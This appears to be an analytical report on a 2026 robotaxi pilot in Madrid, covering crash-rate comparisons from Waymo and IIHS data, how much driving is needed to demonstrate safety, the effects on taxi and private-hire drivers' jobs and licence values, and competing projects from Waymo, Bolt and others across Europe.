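1. **Count cars instead of crashes.** If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Waymo counts every one of its cars that is in a crash, so it has to count human-driven cars in the same way. Otherwise people would look nearly twice as safe as they are.
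2. **Match the roads.** Waymo uses police crash records and traffic estimates for passenger cars in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways.
3. **Match the districts.** Crashes are more common in dense parts of a city, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.
4. **Add the crashes that police never hear about.** A federal estimate puts these at 32% of injury crashes, so for every 68 in the police records Waymo adds another 32.

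Waymo also publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, so that others can redo the calculation.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, instead read the description of each crash reported to NHTSA and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They didn't add unreported human crashes or give extra weight to busy districts.

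| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless distance | 437 million km, to June 2026 | 80 million km, 2021 to 2024 |
| Waymo cars in injury crashes, per million km | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Human-driven cars in injury crashes, per million km | 2.34 | 0.93 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

The reductions almost match, although the human crash rate in Waymo's analysis is two and a half times the one in the IIHS study. Each method is consistent because it treats robotaxis and human drivers in a similar way. Comparing Waymo's 0.42 with the IIHS human rate of 0.93 would mix the two methods and misleadingly show a reduction of only 55%. Anyone who publishes a crash rate for Madrid will need a human rate that counts the same kinds of crash.

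### What critics object to

Waymo's evidence for the safety of its cars is weakest on deaths. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* quotes Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying, "No one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet." He thinks getting enough data will take a billion miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers its mileage too low for a reliable result.

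Another problem is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in crashes had nobody inside. This explains part of the reduction in injuries, but probably not most of it, because crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and airbags can go off whether or not anyone is in the robotaxi.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. The average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a car "safe". A robotaxi in Madrid would often replace a professional driver, who may well have a better record than average. Waymo says it can't compare its cars with such drivers because there are no suitable public data on taxis and ride-hailing cars.

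A group called Impact NYC reported that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a much higher rate of serious ones. Miller, who writes the transport newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the finding. It is unreliable at best, because Waymo's published figures imply only about three serious-injury crashes in all its driverless driving, and one or two more would change the rate a great deal.

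Critics have also objected that Waymo's own researchers did most of the analysis. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a defender of the figures who agreed that outside work would be more credible, but pointed out that anyone could use the data. The IIHS researchers have since done some outside analysis, though they still relied on Waymo for the mileage.

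Some people would object even if the safety statistics were perfect. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes the argument that a drug company can't skip clinical trial rules by saying that people would die of cancer anyway. He finds both this argument and the statistical one compelling.

The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries in the cities studied is strong. Two quite different methods gave nearly the same answer, and most of the objections are about deaths or how to interpret the result.

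### Why Waymo's result can't be lent to WeRide

Two Level 4 systems can differ greatly, and knowing that both operate in the same city is not enough to predict how each will fare. In 2023 Waymo and Cruise, which General Motors then owned, were both running driverless Level 4 cars in San Francisco. That October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise took its driverless cars off the road. Waymo kept operating and expanded.

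WeRide's software, sensors, vehicles and remote staff all differ from Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to Waymo in new cities. Waymo's own estimates range from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco.

AVOMO's work on Waymo cars in the United States doesn't close the gap, because AVOMO doesn't write the software that drives them.

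### What a year without an injury would show

Suppose the Madrid vans drove for a year without an injury crash. If the true rate is *r* injury crashes per kilometre, the chance of having none in *n* kilometres is e^(−*rn*). This chance is 5% when *r* is about 3/*n* and lower at higher rates, so the 95% upper limit on the rate after *n* kilometres without an injury crash is about 3/*n*.

If each of the twenty vans drives 200 kilometres a day, which is an assumption, the fleet covers 1.46 million kilometres in a year:

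20 × 200 × 365 = 1,460,000 km

3 ÷ 1.46 million km ≈ 2.05 crashes per million km

The IIHS study gives a human rate of 0.93 injury crashes per million kilometres on city roads other than freeways. At that rate, human drivers would average about 1.4 injury crashes over the distance the vans drive in a year, and would have none in about one year in four. If the vans had no injury crashes in a year, the upper limit on their crash rate would still be more than twice the human rate, so they could be twice as dangerous as the average driver.

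One or two injury crashes in the year would be only weak evidence that the vans drive less safely than average drivers. Bad luck would become an unlikely explanation at four crashes, because average drivers would have four or more in only about one year in twenty.

The result depends on which human crash rate is used. Compared with the rate of 2.34 in Waymo's analysis, the same perfect year would be just enough to show that the vans were safer than human drivers. But that rate includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives extra weight to busy parts of American cities. Sanchinarro's wide avenues differ greatly from central San Francisco, and the lower rate is the more cautious choice. Neither rate comes from Madrid, so the example shows the scale of the problem and shouldn't be used to judge the actual fleet.

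Fatal crashes are much rarer. In the IIHS study, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one every 73 million kilometres. To show a lower rate than human drivers, the vans would have to drive about 219 million kilometres without a fatal crash.

| What a perfect record would show | Distance needed | 20 vans | 200 vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower injury-crash rate than human drivers | 3.2 million km | 2.2 years | 12 weeks |
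| A rate at least 81% lower, the reduction IIHS found for Waymo | 17 million km | 12 years | 14 months |
| A lower fatal-crash rate than human drivers | 219 million km | 150 years | 15 years |

A perfect record over such long distances is also unlikely, because even a very good driver can be hit by a bad one. One fatal crash would raise the distance needed in the last row to about 346 million kilometres. This is partly why Koopman's figure is so high. Spain has about a third as many road deaths per inhabitant as the United States, so a fair test in Madrid might take even longer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper that Schneier cites, argues that other measures will have to supplement such comparisons.

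WeRide is much better placed than the pilot to produce an injury crash rate. If its roughly 600 cars in the Middle East each drove 200 kilometres a day, they would cover 3.2 million kilometres in 27 days. Not all of them run every day, and some may still have safety operators, but after a year of driverless service WeRide has very probably driven far enough to calculate a meaningful rate.

### Why supervised kilometres count for little

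The calculation for Madrid assumes that the system drives alone, but in the pilot a safety operator is there to prevent the crashes that the calculation counts.

If a van in Hortaleza fails to detect a cyclist and the operator brakes in time, no crash is recorded, even if this happens every day. A year without injuries would therefore be evidence that the van and the operator are safe together, which matters to people in Madrid now, but it would be little evidence of how safely the van drives on its own.

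The American data offer slight evidence of this effect. Among crashes serious enough to report to the police, Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated car was, or may have been, the main cause in 19 of 105 cases with nobody in the driver's seat and 4 of 53 with an operator on board. The numbers are small and come from different companies, but they are consistent with operators catching many of the system's mistakes. Operators can do much less to stop another driver from running into the back of the car.

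Operators also miss hazards. In 2018 a test car from Uber's former self-driving division killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the operator behind the wheel was looking at a phone. A good system is harder to supervise because the operator has to stay alert for a mistake that may happen once a week.

Supervised driving still provides useful evidence about safety if the companies analyse each takeover. Engineers can replay the scene in simulation without the operator's intervention and estimate whether the van would have hit anything, and how hard. One takeover because the van failed to detect a child matters more than a hundred because of badly parked lorries. Outsiders would therefore need to see how the companies analysed the takeovers as well as how many there were.

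### Which figures would help

The DGT is due to receive most of the necessary data, including how far each van drives with the system switched on. The United States does not require companies to report that mileage. IIHS wants NHTSA to require it, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), but legislation on automated cars has stalled in Congress.

Adapted to Madrid, the recommendations of Teoh and colleagues would mean publishing:

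- the distance driven each month in each area, divided into manual, supervised and driverless driving
- one record for each crash, with the type of crash and who or what was driving just before the impact
- injuries on the same scale that the police use for other crashes, and whether an airbag went off
- whether remote staff were advising the van or driving it

While the vans have safety operators, the list should include takeovers that prevented a crash. It should also include times when a van blocks traffic, which crash statistics don't count.

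WeRide could help most by publishing how far its vehicles have driven without a driver in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and how many injury crashes they have had there. These figures wouldn't show how well the vans will handle Madrid's roundabouts, but they would give the DGT and the public a starting point for judging the vans' safety.

The comparison also needs a crash rate for human drivers in Madrid. Moove Cars Group almost certainly has mileage and insurance claims records for its private-hire cars there. Those cars have professional drivers and make the same kinds of trip as the vans, so their record would be a fairer comparison than any average from California or Arizona.

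## What the pilot means for taxi and private-hire drivers

Twenty supervised vans take hardly any work from Madrid's drivers. Each van needs a safety operator whenever it is on the road, so for now the pilot probably employs more people per car than Uber's ordinary service does. Drivers' jobs are at risk once the vans run without operators and the fleet grows. Five hundred driverless vans could do the work of roughly 1,000 to 1,700 drivers.

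The pilot is likely to affect private-hire drivers before taxi drivers, because the regional government reportedly plans to put robotaxis on existing VTC licences. Each robotaxi would then replace a car that a person drives today. Taxi owners could see their licences, often bought with a loan, lose value long before they lose any passengers to robotaxis.

### The size of the two trades

In April the Comunidad de Madrid (2026) estimated that about 18,000 people needed its new permit to drive VTC cars in the region. If two drivers share each car, that makes about 9,000 cars. The capital has had roughly 15,700 taxi licences for years. Some taxi owners hire a second driver, so there are more taxi drivers than licences. Together the two trades have about 25,000 cars and well over 30,000 drivers.

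Spain had 62,406 taxi licences and 24,764 VTC licences in March, according to Freeman (2026) in *Robotaxis are coming to Spain, but who pays the price?* On these figures, Madrid has about a quarter of the country's taxis and more than a third of its VTC cars.

VTC drivers mostly work for large companies. *Informe sobre las VTC* (2022), from the free-market think tank Instituto Juan de Mariana, found that five firms ran almost all of Spain's VTC licences. Many taxi drivers, by contrast, are small business owners with a single licence.

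There seems to be no reliable public figure for what drivers in Madrid earn. An employed VTC driver is entitled to at least the minimum wage (€16,576 in 2025), and companies commonly add a share of the fares above a target. The ordinary legal limit for these employees is 40 hours a week, averaged over the year. A self-employed taxi owner has no guaranteed minimum income and is not covered by that limit. The owner keeps what is left after fuel, insurance, repairs and any loan payments, and often works much longer than 40 hours a week to earn enough.

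### Why a taxi licence can lose value before its owner loses work

Town councils grant taxi licences, and the region can make rules that fix their maximum number, according to a Comunidad de Madrid report on the taxi and private-hire trades. The number hardly changes, so a newcomer usually has to buy a licence from someone who is leaving. The price doesn't include a car. Many buyers borrow the money and expect to sell the licence when they retire.

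A buyer is really paying for future income, which is why the price can fall early. Suppose a licence brings in €12,000 a year more than its owner could earn in another job. If buyers want a return of 8% a year and expect the extra income to last indefinitely, the licence is worth:

€12,000 ÷ 0.08 = €150,000

Now suppose buyers become convinced that driverless cars will wipe out the extra income in ten years' time. The licence is then worth only ten years of it:

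€12,000 × (1 − 1.08⁻¹⁰) ÷ 0.08 ≈ €80,500

The licence's price has fallen by almost half, although the owner has as many passengers as before. An owner who had just bought it for €150,000, using €50,000 of savings and a €100,000 loan, would lose the savings by selling and still owe about €19,500. Keeping the licence would mean paying about €1,060 a month on a ten-year loan at 5%. These are round numbers for illustration, not market prices, and nobody has reported that robotaxis have affected licence prices in Madrid.

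Something similar happened in New York, where taxi licences, known as medallions, sold for more than $1 million around 2014 and for less than $200,000 a few years later. Uber and Lyft had taken many of the passengers, and a lending bubble had burst. Many owners could not repay their loans, and in 2021 the city agreed to a debt relief scheme. The competing cars all had human drivers, so taxi licences can lose most of their value even without competition from robotaxis.

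Madrid has made it easier to sell a licence. A regional reform of December 2023 raised the number of licences one owner may hold from three to 15. The region first proposed 50 but chose a more gradual increase after objections, according to the Comunidad de Madrid's *Memoria extendida del análisis de impacto normativo del proyecto de decreto* (2023). The reform also ended a rule that made sellers wait two years before acquiring another licence. Having more potential buyers should support the price, though an owner with 15 licences can survive a bad year far more easily than a family with one.

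VTC licences are also worth money, but mostly to companies. Their value could even rise if every robotaxi needs one and the region issues no new licences.

### Robotaxis on existing VTC licences

The Madrid region appears to be planning to reuse up to 100 existing VTC licences for robotaxis, according to a July article by Vallejo (2026), *Madrid se prepara para tener robotaxis este otoño*, which draws on reporting by El Confidencial. Each robotaxi would also need a special regional permit for automated transport. Issuing new VTC licences would probably have caused another conflict with taxi drivers, which the region wanted to avoid.

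If this account is right, the region has gone further in planning a licence for robotaxis than it has said publicly. That would also explain the 100 vehicles mentioned in Rueda's October article. El Confidencial's sources described the regulation and the licences as settled by July. But the text of the special permit doesn't seem to be public, and nobody has reported that any of the vans has one.

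The region would apparently share the 100 licences among all interested robotaxi companies, so WeRide and Uber would need a higher cap to run the "hundreds" of cars they have in mind. Raising the cap would give taxi associations an obvious occasion to object.

Reusing licences keeps the number of cars competing with taxis the same, but private-hire (VTC) drivers lose a car to drive each time a company moves a licence to a robotaxi.

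Moove Cars is to provide the licences for the Madrid project, according to Vallejo, and Uber owns 30% of that company. Uber therefore has a financial interest in both the cars with drivers and the robotaxis, and may not want the robotaxis to undercut the cars with drivers too quickly. But Moove Cars can move drivers and licences between the two without negotiating with a competitor.

### The work in one car

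A car that runs two eight-hour shifts every day needs 5,840 hours of driving a year, or 3.3 full-time jobs if each employee works 1,750 hours. Most VTC cars in Madrid probably run fewer hours, because two full-time drivers would cover only about ten hours a day.

The table compares a fully staffed two-shift car with a robotaxi that runs the same hours. It uses WeRide's ratio in China of one remote assistant for 40 cars and AVOMO's ratio in the US of one depot specialist for two cars.

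| Full-time jobs per car | Car with a driver | Robotaxi with a safety operator | Driverless robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving or supervising | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Remote assistance | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Charging, cleaning and repairs | Not counted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.3 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

Ordinary cars also need cleaning and repairs, but drivers do some of this themselves and outside garages do much of the rest. Counting that work would slightly widen the gap in jobs between ordinary cars and robotaxis. Having more remote staff per car would narrow it. With one assistant for every ten cars, the driverless total would rise to about 0.8.

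At these hours, the twenty vans would need about 67 safety operators and ten depot staff. The companies haven't published their actual staffing numbers, which may be lower while the vans are mapping and testing. Without the operators, the same fleet would need about 12 people.

Experienced VTC drivers are natural candidates for the supervising jobs. If the vans carry passengers under VTC licences, the operators will probably also need the region's driver permit. But the jobs will end once the vans go driverless, so they probably won't last long.

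The jobs that remain are different from driving, and some may not be in Madrid. A van has to be charged and cleaned near where it runs, but a remote assistant could work from another country. Driverless cars also create small one-off jobs. Freeman reports that companies in the United States have paid food-delivery drivers to close robotaxi doors that passengers left open. One driver received €9.74, and another was offered up to €20.

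A driver's job involves more than driving. The region's permit exam covers Spanish, navigation, local routes, first aid and accessibility. Software can handle the navigation, but it can't help a wheelchair user into the van. The city council has been trying to increase the number of wheelchair-accessible taxis, and drivers of those taxis are probably less threatened by driverless vans than other drivers are.

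### From twenty cars to several hundred

A robotaxi that replaces a car shared by two drivers removes two jobs. If it ran 16 hours a day and also drew passengers away from other cars, it could take over the work of 3.3 drivers. The ranges below use two drivers per robotaxi for the low end and 3.3 for the high end. They assume that the robotaxis are driverless and that every ride replaces one in a taxi or VTC car.

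| Robotaxis | Share of Madrid's 25,000 taxis and VTC cars | Driving jobs replaced | Other jobs created |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, the present permit | 0.08% | 40 to 67 | 12 |
| 100, the reported cap | 0.4% | 200 to 330 | 58 |
| 500 | 2% | 1,000 to 1,670 | 290 |

The losses would be smaller if cheap robotaxi rides attracted people who would otherwise have taken the metro or stayed at home, or if the vans spent much of the day waiting, as they might in a small zone.

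Even 500 robotaxis need not lead to mass dismissals. Assuming one VTC driver in ten leaves the trade each year, companies would have about 1,800 vacancies a year and could shrink their workforce by leaving some of them unfilled. This would affect people looking for their first driving job before it affected current drivers.

The effect would also be much stronger in some places than in others. If Madrid's taxis and VTC cars were spread evenly across the municipality's 600 square kilometres, about 1,000 of them would be in an area the size of the test zone. Adding twenty vans would increase that number by 2%, while 200 vans confined to the zone would make up about one in six of the taxis, VTC cars and vans there. The real share would probably be higher, because drivers tend to gather in the city centre and at the airport.

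Airport service could matter a great deal to taxi drivers, because long airport trips are an important source of their income. Valdebebas, in Hortaleza, lies next to Terminal 4, but the companies have not said whether the vans will be able to serve the airport.

### Reactions in Madrid

Drivers are worried, but it is hard to tell who is speaking for them. *Los robotaxis ponen en jaque al sector en España* (2026), an agency story published in Diario de Navarra on 25 October, reported that the sector feared for its jobs and that companies expected robotaxis to cost less than drivers.

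The obvious groups to speak for taxi owners on robotaxis are the Federación Profesional del Taxi, the Asociación Gremial de Autotaxi de Madrid and the Asociación Madrileña del Taxi, which the city council consulted when it revised its taxi rules in 2025. A brief news search found no lawsuit or protest against the pilot, and no statement on it from these groups or from any named VTC employers' association, trade union or political party. Some of them have very likely commented, since the project has been in the news for six months.

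In January 2019, Madrid's taxi drivers began a 16-day strike over VTC rules. Jorge Otero (2026) writes in *El transporte urbano entra en una nueva era con menos taxis* that relations between taxi and VTC drivers have calmed since then, although the two groups still get along badly. This calm may end once the vans start taking fares, or if the region tries to raise the cap of 100. Regional and municipal elections are due in May 2027, which would give both sides a reason to speak up.

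The same search found no direct reply on jobs from Uber, AVOMO or the regional government. In September, the Comunidad de Madrid promised a service of autonomous "cars and taxis". This may mean it wants taxi owners to take part, but the phrase could just be a loose name for robotaxis.

The clearest case for going ahead is *Madrid y el momento del coche autónomo* (Dans, 2026), an opinion piece by a professor of innovation at IE University. Dans accepts that the technology will affect jobs in the medium term, but argues that delay protects nobody, because other cities will learn first and Madrid will end up buying what they have developed.

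Delay does protect some people, even if he is right about the city as a whole. A taxi owner with five years left on a loan, or a driver of 60, would be much better off if driverless cars arrived in six years instead of two. Whether their gain justifies making passengers wait for cheaper rides is a political choice. The city could also help owners and drivers directly, for instance by offering retraining or buying back licences.

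Freeman also objects that taxi owners spend their income locally, while technology companies would take the money elsewhere. The earlier cost example supports this, because WeRide's fee makes up more than half the daily cost of a driverless car. The change would be smaller for someone who already uses Uber, since the company takes a share of those fares too.

### Does Madrid have too few drivers?

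The companies could argue that robotaxis would fill jobs that nobody wants. There is some evidence of a driver shortage. The Ayuntamiento de Madrid's *Memoria de análisis de impacto normativo del Anteproyecto de Ordenanza* (2025) lists an increase in the number of taxi drivers among the effects by which the council will judge its new rules, which suggests that the council doesn't think there are already enough.

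VTC companies have a more immediate problem, because since October they have been allowed to employ only drivers who hold the regional permit. By 10 April the Comunidad de Madrid had issued just over 6,700 permits, about 3,900 of them to people with enough past experience to skip the exam. That left some 11,300 of the estimated 18,000 drivers without one. Exam sessions in April had room for about 2,150 candidates. If every place was taken and candidates passed at the earlier rate of about 77%, those sessions would have produced around 1,650 more permits.

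Either the region issued permits much faster over the summer, or companies lost drivers in October. No later count seems to be public. Paperwork causes this kind of driver shortage, and more exams would solve it sooner than robotaxis could. Twenty vans with safety operators would make it slightly worse, because the operators would come from the same pool of workers.

### Forecasts and measurements

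The most alarming forecasts count every driver's job as lost. When Waymo began testing five cars in New York, the city's taxi federation threatened to bring traffic to a halt, according to *Taxistas amenazan con paralizar Nueva York si entran en funcionamiento robotaxis autónomos*, an EFE report in El Venezolano Houston. The federation's spokesman, Fernando Mateo, said that 200,000 drivers would lose their jobs. That figure includes everyone who drives for a living in the city, so it can't be used to estimate how many jobs would be lost to five robotaxis, or even several thousand.

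The search found no study or official statistics from 2025 or 2026 that isolated the effect of robotaxis on drivers' earnings, trips or employment, even in cities with large fleets. This doesn't mean the effect is small. Earnings also change with fares, tourism and the number of drivers, so a fall after robotaxis arrive wouldn't by itself show that they caused it.

Taxis in Spain have already faced a new competitor, VTC cars, though these have human drivers. According to Otero, the country had 5.8 taxis for every VTC car in 2018 and 2.2 by September 2026. (The March licence counts give 2.5, so he must have used a different source or date.) His ratios imply that VTC cars grew from about 15% of the combined fleet to about 31%. The number of taxi licences fell only slowly over that period.

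This suggests that taxis can survive a large new competitor. It doesn't show that their owners earn as much as before, because owners usually keep their licences even when they earn less, especially if they have a loan to repay. Driverless cars could also be tougher competition than VTC cars, whose operators have to pay drivers too.

A useful study in Madrid would compare drivers' hourly takings in the test zone with those in a similar district without robotaxis, before and after the service opened. Uber and Moove Cars should have the data for VTC cars, and taxi-booking apps could supply some for taxis. The effect of twenty vans would almost certainly be too small to distinguish from normal variation in takings, but the effect of two hundred in the same zone might be large enough to measure.

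## Whether Madrid is first, and who else is coming

Madrid cannot be the first European city with a commercial robotaxi service. Zagreb has had one since April 2026, and people in London have been able to order a robotaxi with a safety operator through Uber since September. Madrid has a stronger claim to be first in Spain, because AVOMO appears to hold the country's first permit to test Level 4 cars. WeRide and Uber haven't sold any robotaxi rides in Spain yet, but nobody has reported any other company doing so either.

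Waymo is the most serious rival in Madrid. It aims to offer driverless rides there in 2027, so it could remove the safety operator before WeRide and Uber do, even if they are the first to charge for supervised rides. Bolt plans to start collecting data in 2027, and little is certain about Cabify.

### What "first" means in each announcement

In June, WeRide and Uber announced Spain's first commercial robotaxi pilot, according to Gasgoo's *WeRide Partners with Uber to Enter Spain* (2026). The qualifier "commercial" is needed because members of the public had already ridden in automated vehicles in Spain for free.

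On 27 January 2025 the Comunidad de Madrid (2025) began a free trial of an automated bus in Leganés, a town south-west of the capital. The bus had room for 52 passengers, and a driver on board could take over. For five days it ran round a 2.3-kilometre loop with four stops, carrying 1,200 people on 84 trips. The Comunidad de Madrid (2025) reported no incidents, but the bus covered only 193 kilometres, about what one robotaxi might drive in a day, so this is very weak evidence of safety. By comparison, nobody has reported any passengers in AVOMO's vans.

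A 12-seat automated bus started running on the campus of the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid about five years before the Leganés trial. WeRide has also operated in Spain before, running one of its small buses in central Barcelona in 2025.

All three were buses on fixed routes, not cars for hire, so they don't contradict the June claim. But the service hasn't opened yet, so the claim will become true only if the companies carry a paying passenger before anyone else does.

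In September the companies called their permit Spain's first national one for Level 4 passenger vehicles. The word "national" adds little, because only the DGT, the national traffic authority, can permit such tests. Anyone who counts a bus as a passenger vehicle could dispute the claim, because Karsan, which built the Leganés bus, also markets its automated buses as Level 4.

The claim holds up for robotaxis. AVOMO's permit is number 02 of 2026 and Waymo's is number 03, and Luis A. reported only these two permits for Level 4 robotaxis in the DGT's register. Number 01 is presumably for another kind of project.

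WeRide and Uber also call Madrid their first joint entry into Europe. It was the first they announced, and in October Monika still wrote that Spain "will be" the partnership's first European market. But Greater Zurich had joined the same programme by August, and WeRide already offers robotaxi rides in that canton. Uber passengers could therefore be riding in WeRide cars in Zurich before they do in Madrid.

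Uber's first autonomous rides in Europe were in Zagreb, not Madrid. They started in August with cars from partners other than WeRide, as Popa reported in *Uber launches its first European robotaxi rides in Zagreb* (2026).

Zagreb had already been selling robotaxi rides for five months when the regional government promised in September that Madrid would be first in Europe with a service of autonomous cars and taxis.

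### Tesla's earlier permit

Tesla received a permit under ES-AV more than nine months before AVOMO did. It covers 19 cars on any road in Spain from 27 November 2025 to 26 November 2027, according to Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Wins Big New Testing Approval in Spain* (2025). The permit is for Level 2 driver assistance, so it doesn't affect AVOMO's claim to the first Level 4 permit. (Tesla North gives the category as "Automated Tourism", which must be a mistranslation of *turismo*, the Spanish word for a passenger car.)

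Tesla's permit is in phase 3, where an onboard safety operator can be optional, and EVMagz mentioned "remote, driverless supervision." That option is no use to a Level 2 system, which needs an attentive driver.

The DGT published the phase of Tesla's permit, so it has probably published the phase of AVOMO's too, even if no news report has repeated it. It also put a fleet of 19 cars in phase 3, which makes it somewhat more likely that AVOMO's 20 vans are in that phase.

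Drivers in Spain cannot yet use Tesla's system outside such tests. Durán (2026) reports in *El FSD de Tesla suma tres nuevas luces verdes provisionales en Europa* that by late September eight countries had provisionally approved the system and three more were considering it, but Spain was still waiting. Approval would let owners use the system under supervision but would not turn their cars into robotaxis.

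### The rivals in Madrid

| Project | Vehicle | Test permit | Stage in early December 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeRide, Uber and AVOMO | WeRide GXR van | FVA-02/2026, 20 vehicles | Mapping and supervised testing; no reported passengers | Paid rides with a safety operator by the end of 2026 |
| Waymo | Jaguar I-PACE | FVA-03/2026, 16 vehicles | Manual driving announced in October; no later report of progress | Driverless rides in 2027 |
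| Bolt | Lucid cars with Nvidia technology | No robotaxi permit reported | Planning | Data collection from 2027; no known date for rides |
| Cabify | Not confirmed | No robotaxi permit reported | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Waymo announced its Madrid plans on 20 October. People will first drive the electric I-PACEs to gather data on the streets and on how local drivers, pedestrians and cyclists behave. The automated system will then drive with a trained specialist at the wheel. Waymo will remove the specialist once it has finished its checks and has the permits it needs.

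Waymo's first test areas are the city of Madrid, Alcobendas and Getafe, which is why Getafe appeared in October's headlines. They overlap with the zone WeRide's vans have been mapping, so people in Alcobendas may see both fleets. Waymo said the manual driving would start within weeks. It has probably begun, but on 6 November Hombrados still described Madrid as a place where tests were only starting.

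Waymo has far more experience than WeRide. It has more than 4,000 vehicles and provides over 500,000 rides a week in 15 American cities, according to Caba Díaz, while WeRide has just over 2,300 robotaxis worldwide. Waymo also publishes its crash record, which could help it with the DGT. Unlike mainland China, the United States has joined one of the road traffic conventions that make a country's safety data eligible in Spain. Waymo would still have to persuade the DGT that roads in Phoenix or San Francisco are similar enough to Madrid's.

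Waymo's target is harder to meet, though. WeRide and Uber need only a few paid rides with a safety operator on board, but Waymo has promised "fully autonomous ride-hailing", and Spain has no ordinary route to that yet. On 24 November the Spanish carmakers' association, ANFAC, was still asking for faster changes to the General Traffic Regulation to allow commercial use of autonomous vehicles (Fuentes, 2026, *El coche autónomo pide paso en España*). The missing decree was almost certainly still a draft then, less than two weeks before 5 December. Waymo might open in 2027 through the national sandbox, but expecting a service for the general public that year looks optimistic.

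The rivals may also compete for licences. If the region does limit robotaxis to 100 VTC licences, and AVOMO and Waymo each use one for every permitted car, 64 will be left for their expansion and for other companies. AVOMO can get licences from its owner. Waymo would need to buy some or find a partner that has them, unless the region gives it another route.

Waymo and Uber are rivals in some places, but Browning mentions that they are partners in Texas and Georgia. They could in principle form a similar partnership in Madrid, but nobody has announced one.

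Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company, announced its programme a day after Waymo. It will combine Lucid's electric cars with Nvidia's Hyperion hardware and Alpamayo driving software. The first cars will collect data to develop and test the system on European roads. WeRide has been recording Madrid's streets since mid-September, so Bolt will start at least three months later, and possibly more than a year.

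Bolt eventually wants at least 25,000 vehicles. Under the EU's current cap of 1,500 a year for each type, reaching that number with one type would take almost 17 years. Bolt wants to use the technology in several kinds of vehicle, which would shorten that, but a fleet that size depends on the EU lifting the cap.

Cabify, a ride-hailing company based in Madrid, would be a natural competitor because it already has customers in the city. But there is too little reliable information on its technology partner, vehicle or timetable to compare it with the others.

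### Why they chose Madrid

The companies give fairly general reasons for choosing Madrid. WeRide, Uber and AVOMO call the region a key gateway for expansion, and Waymo presents Madrid as the start of a long-term plan for Spain. Waymo also emphasises safety. Caba Díaz cites its record alongside the 1,119 deaths on Spain's interurban roads in 2025, but that figure is a poor guide to how many lives robotaxis could save in Madrid, because most of their trips would be on city streets.

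Madrid is Waymo's third European city, after London and Munich, according to *Waymo Starts Tests in Madrid* (Herger, 2026). Waymo plans to carry passengers in Madrid in 2027 but in Munich only in 2028, so it evidently expects Madrid to be quicker.

The test rules are probably part of the reason, since experienced companies can skip the early phases and one permit can cover the whole country, as Tesla's does. The DGT also wants this business. Tesla North quotes it as saying ES-AV is meant "to position Spain as a pioneer and leader" in automated vehicles. Companies therefore get a sympathetic regulator, but the DGT also has an interest in the success of projects it may have to suspend.

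Frank McCleary, a partner at the consultancy Arthur D. Little, told Browning that Madrid could help show whether robotaxis work as a business, while London tests what the technology can do. He thinks Madrid's roads and regulatory approach may let companies progress sooner than in more complex markets. Wide avenues and little snow make the city easier to drive in than many others. He is right about the regulation of testing, but ANFAC complained in November that the rules for commercial service are too slow.

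The region's public backing for the pilot and Uber's stake in Moove Cars help WeRide and Uber more than they help Waymo.

### How far other European cities have got

Munich comes after Madrid on Waymo's schedule. London is ahead of Madrid because Uber and the British company Wayve launched a service there at the start of September, according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). The cars are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es and still have drivers on board, according to Lewis's *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* (2026).

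London is a useful precedent for the first stage in Madrid. According to Ingham's *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London* (2026), Transport for London gave robotaxis ordinary private-hire licences in August. Those licences require a human driver, much as a VTC licence does in Madrid. Britain has also had a separate permit for driverless taxis since May, but Popa found in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) that nobody had used it by early September. Madrid has no equivalent permit, so it could follow London in running a supervised service but not in moving to a driverless one.

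WeRide offers robotaxi rides in the canton of Zurich and runs a small bus there with no safety operator on board. This is the company's best evidence from Europe, but the DGT can't simply recognise a Swiss permit.

Zagreb has gone furthest with robotaxis. The Chinese company Pony.ai and the Croatian company Verne began selling rides to the public there on 8 April, according to *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026). The cars had safety operators, according to The Next Web's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service is live in Zagreb* (2026). The service area covered about 90 square kilometres and included the airport, according to Vimal's *Pony.ai launches Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026). That is more than three times the size of the zone where WeRide's vans started in Madrid.

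On 10 September, the day AVOMO's permit became public, Pony.ai and Verne announced that they had begun carrying passengers in Zagreb with nobody in the driver's seat. The first route ran 22 kilometres between Verne's headquarters and the airport, according to *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb* (Sia, 2026). *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* (Popa, 2026) called these Europe's first fully driverless passenger rides, which is true only if WeRide's bus in Switzerland doesn't count. The passengers were all invited guests, so the rides were not yet open to the paying public (Avto-magazin, *Zagreb naredil velik korak proti robotaksijem*, 2026).

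Zagreb went from paid supervised rides to a driverless trial in five months. If Madrid opened on 31 December 2026 and kept the same pace, guests could ride without a safety operator in early June 2027. At Abu Dhabi's pace, it would take about six months longer, but Abu Dhabi's driverless cars carried paying passengers from the start.
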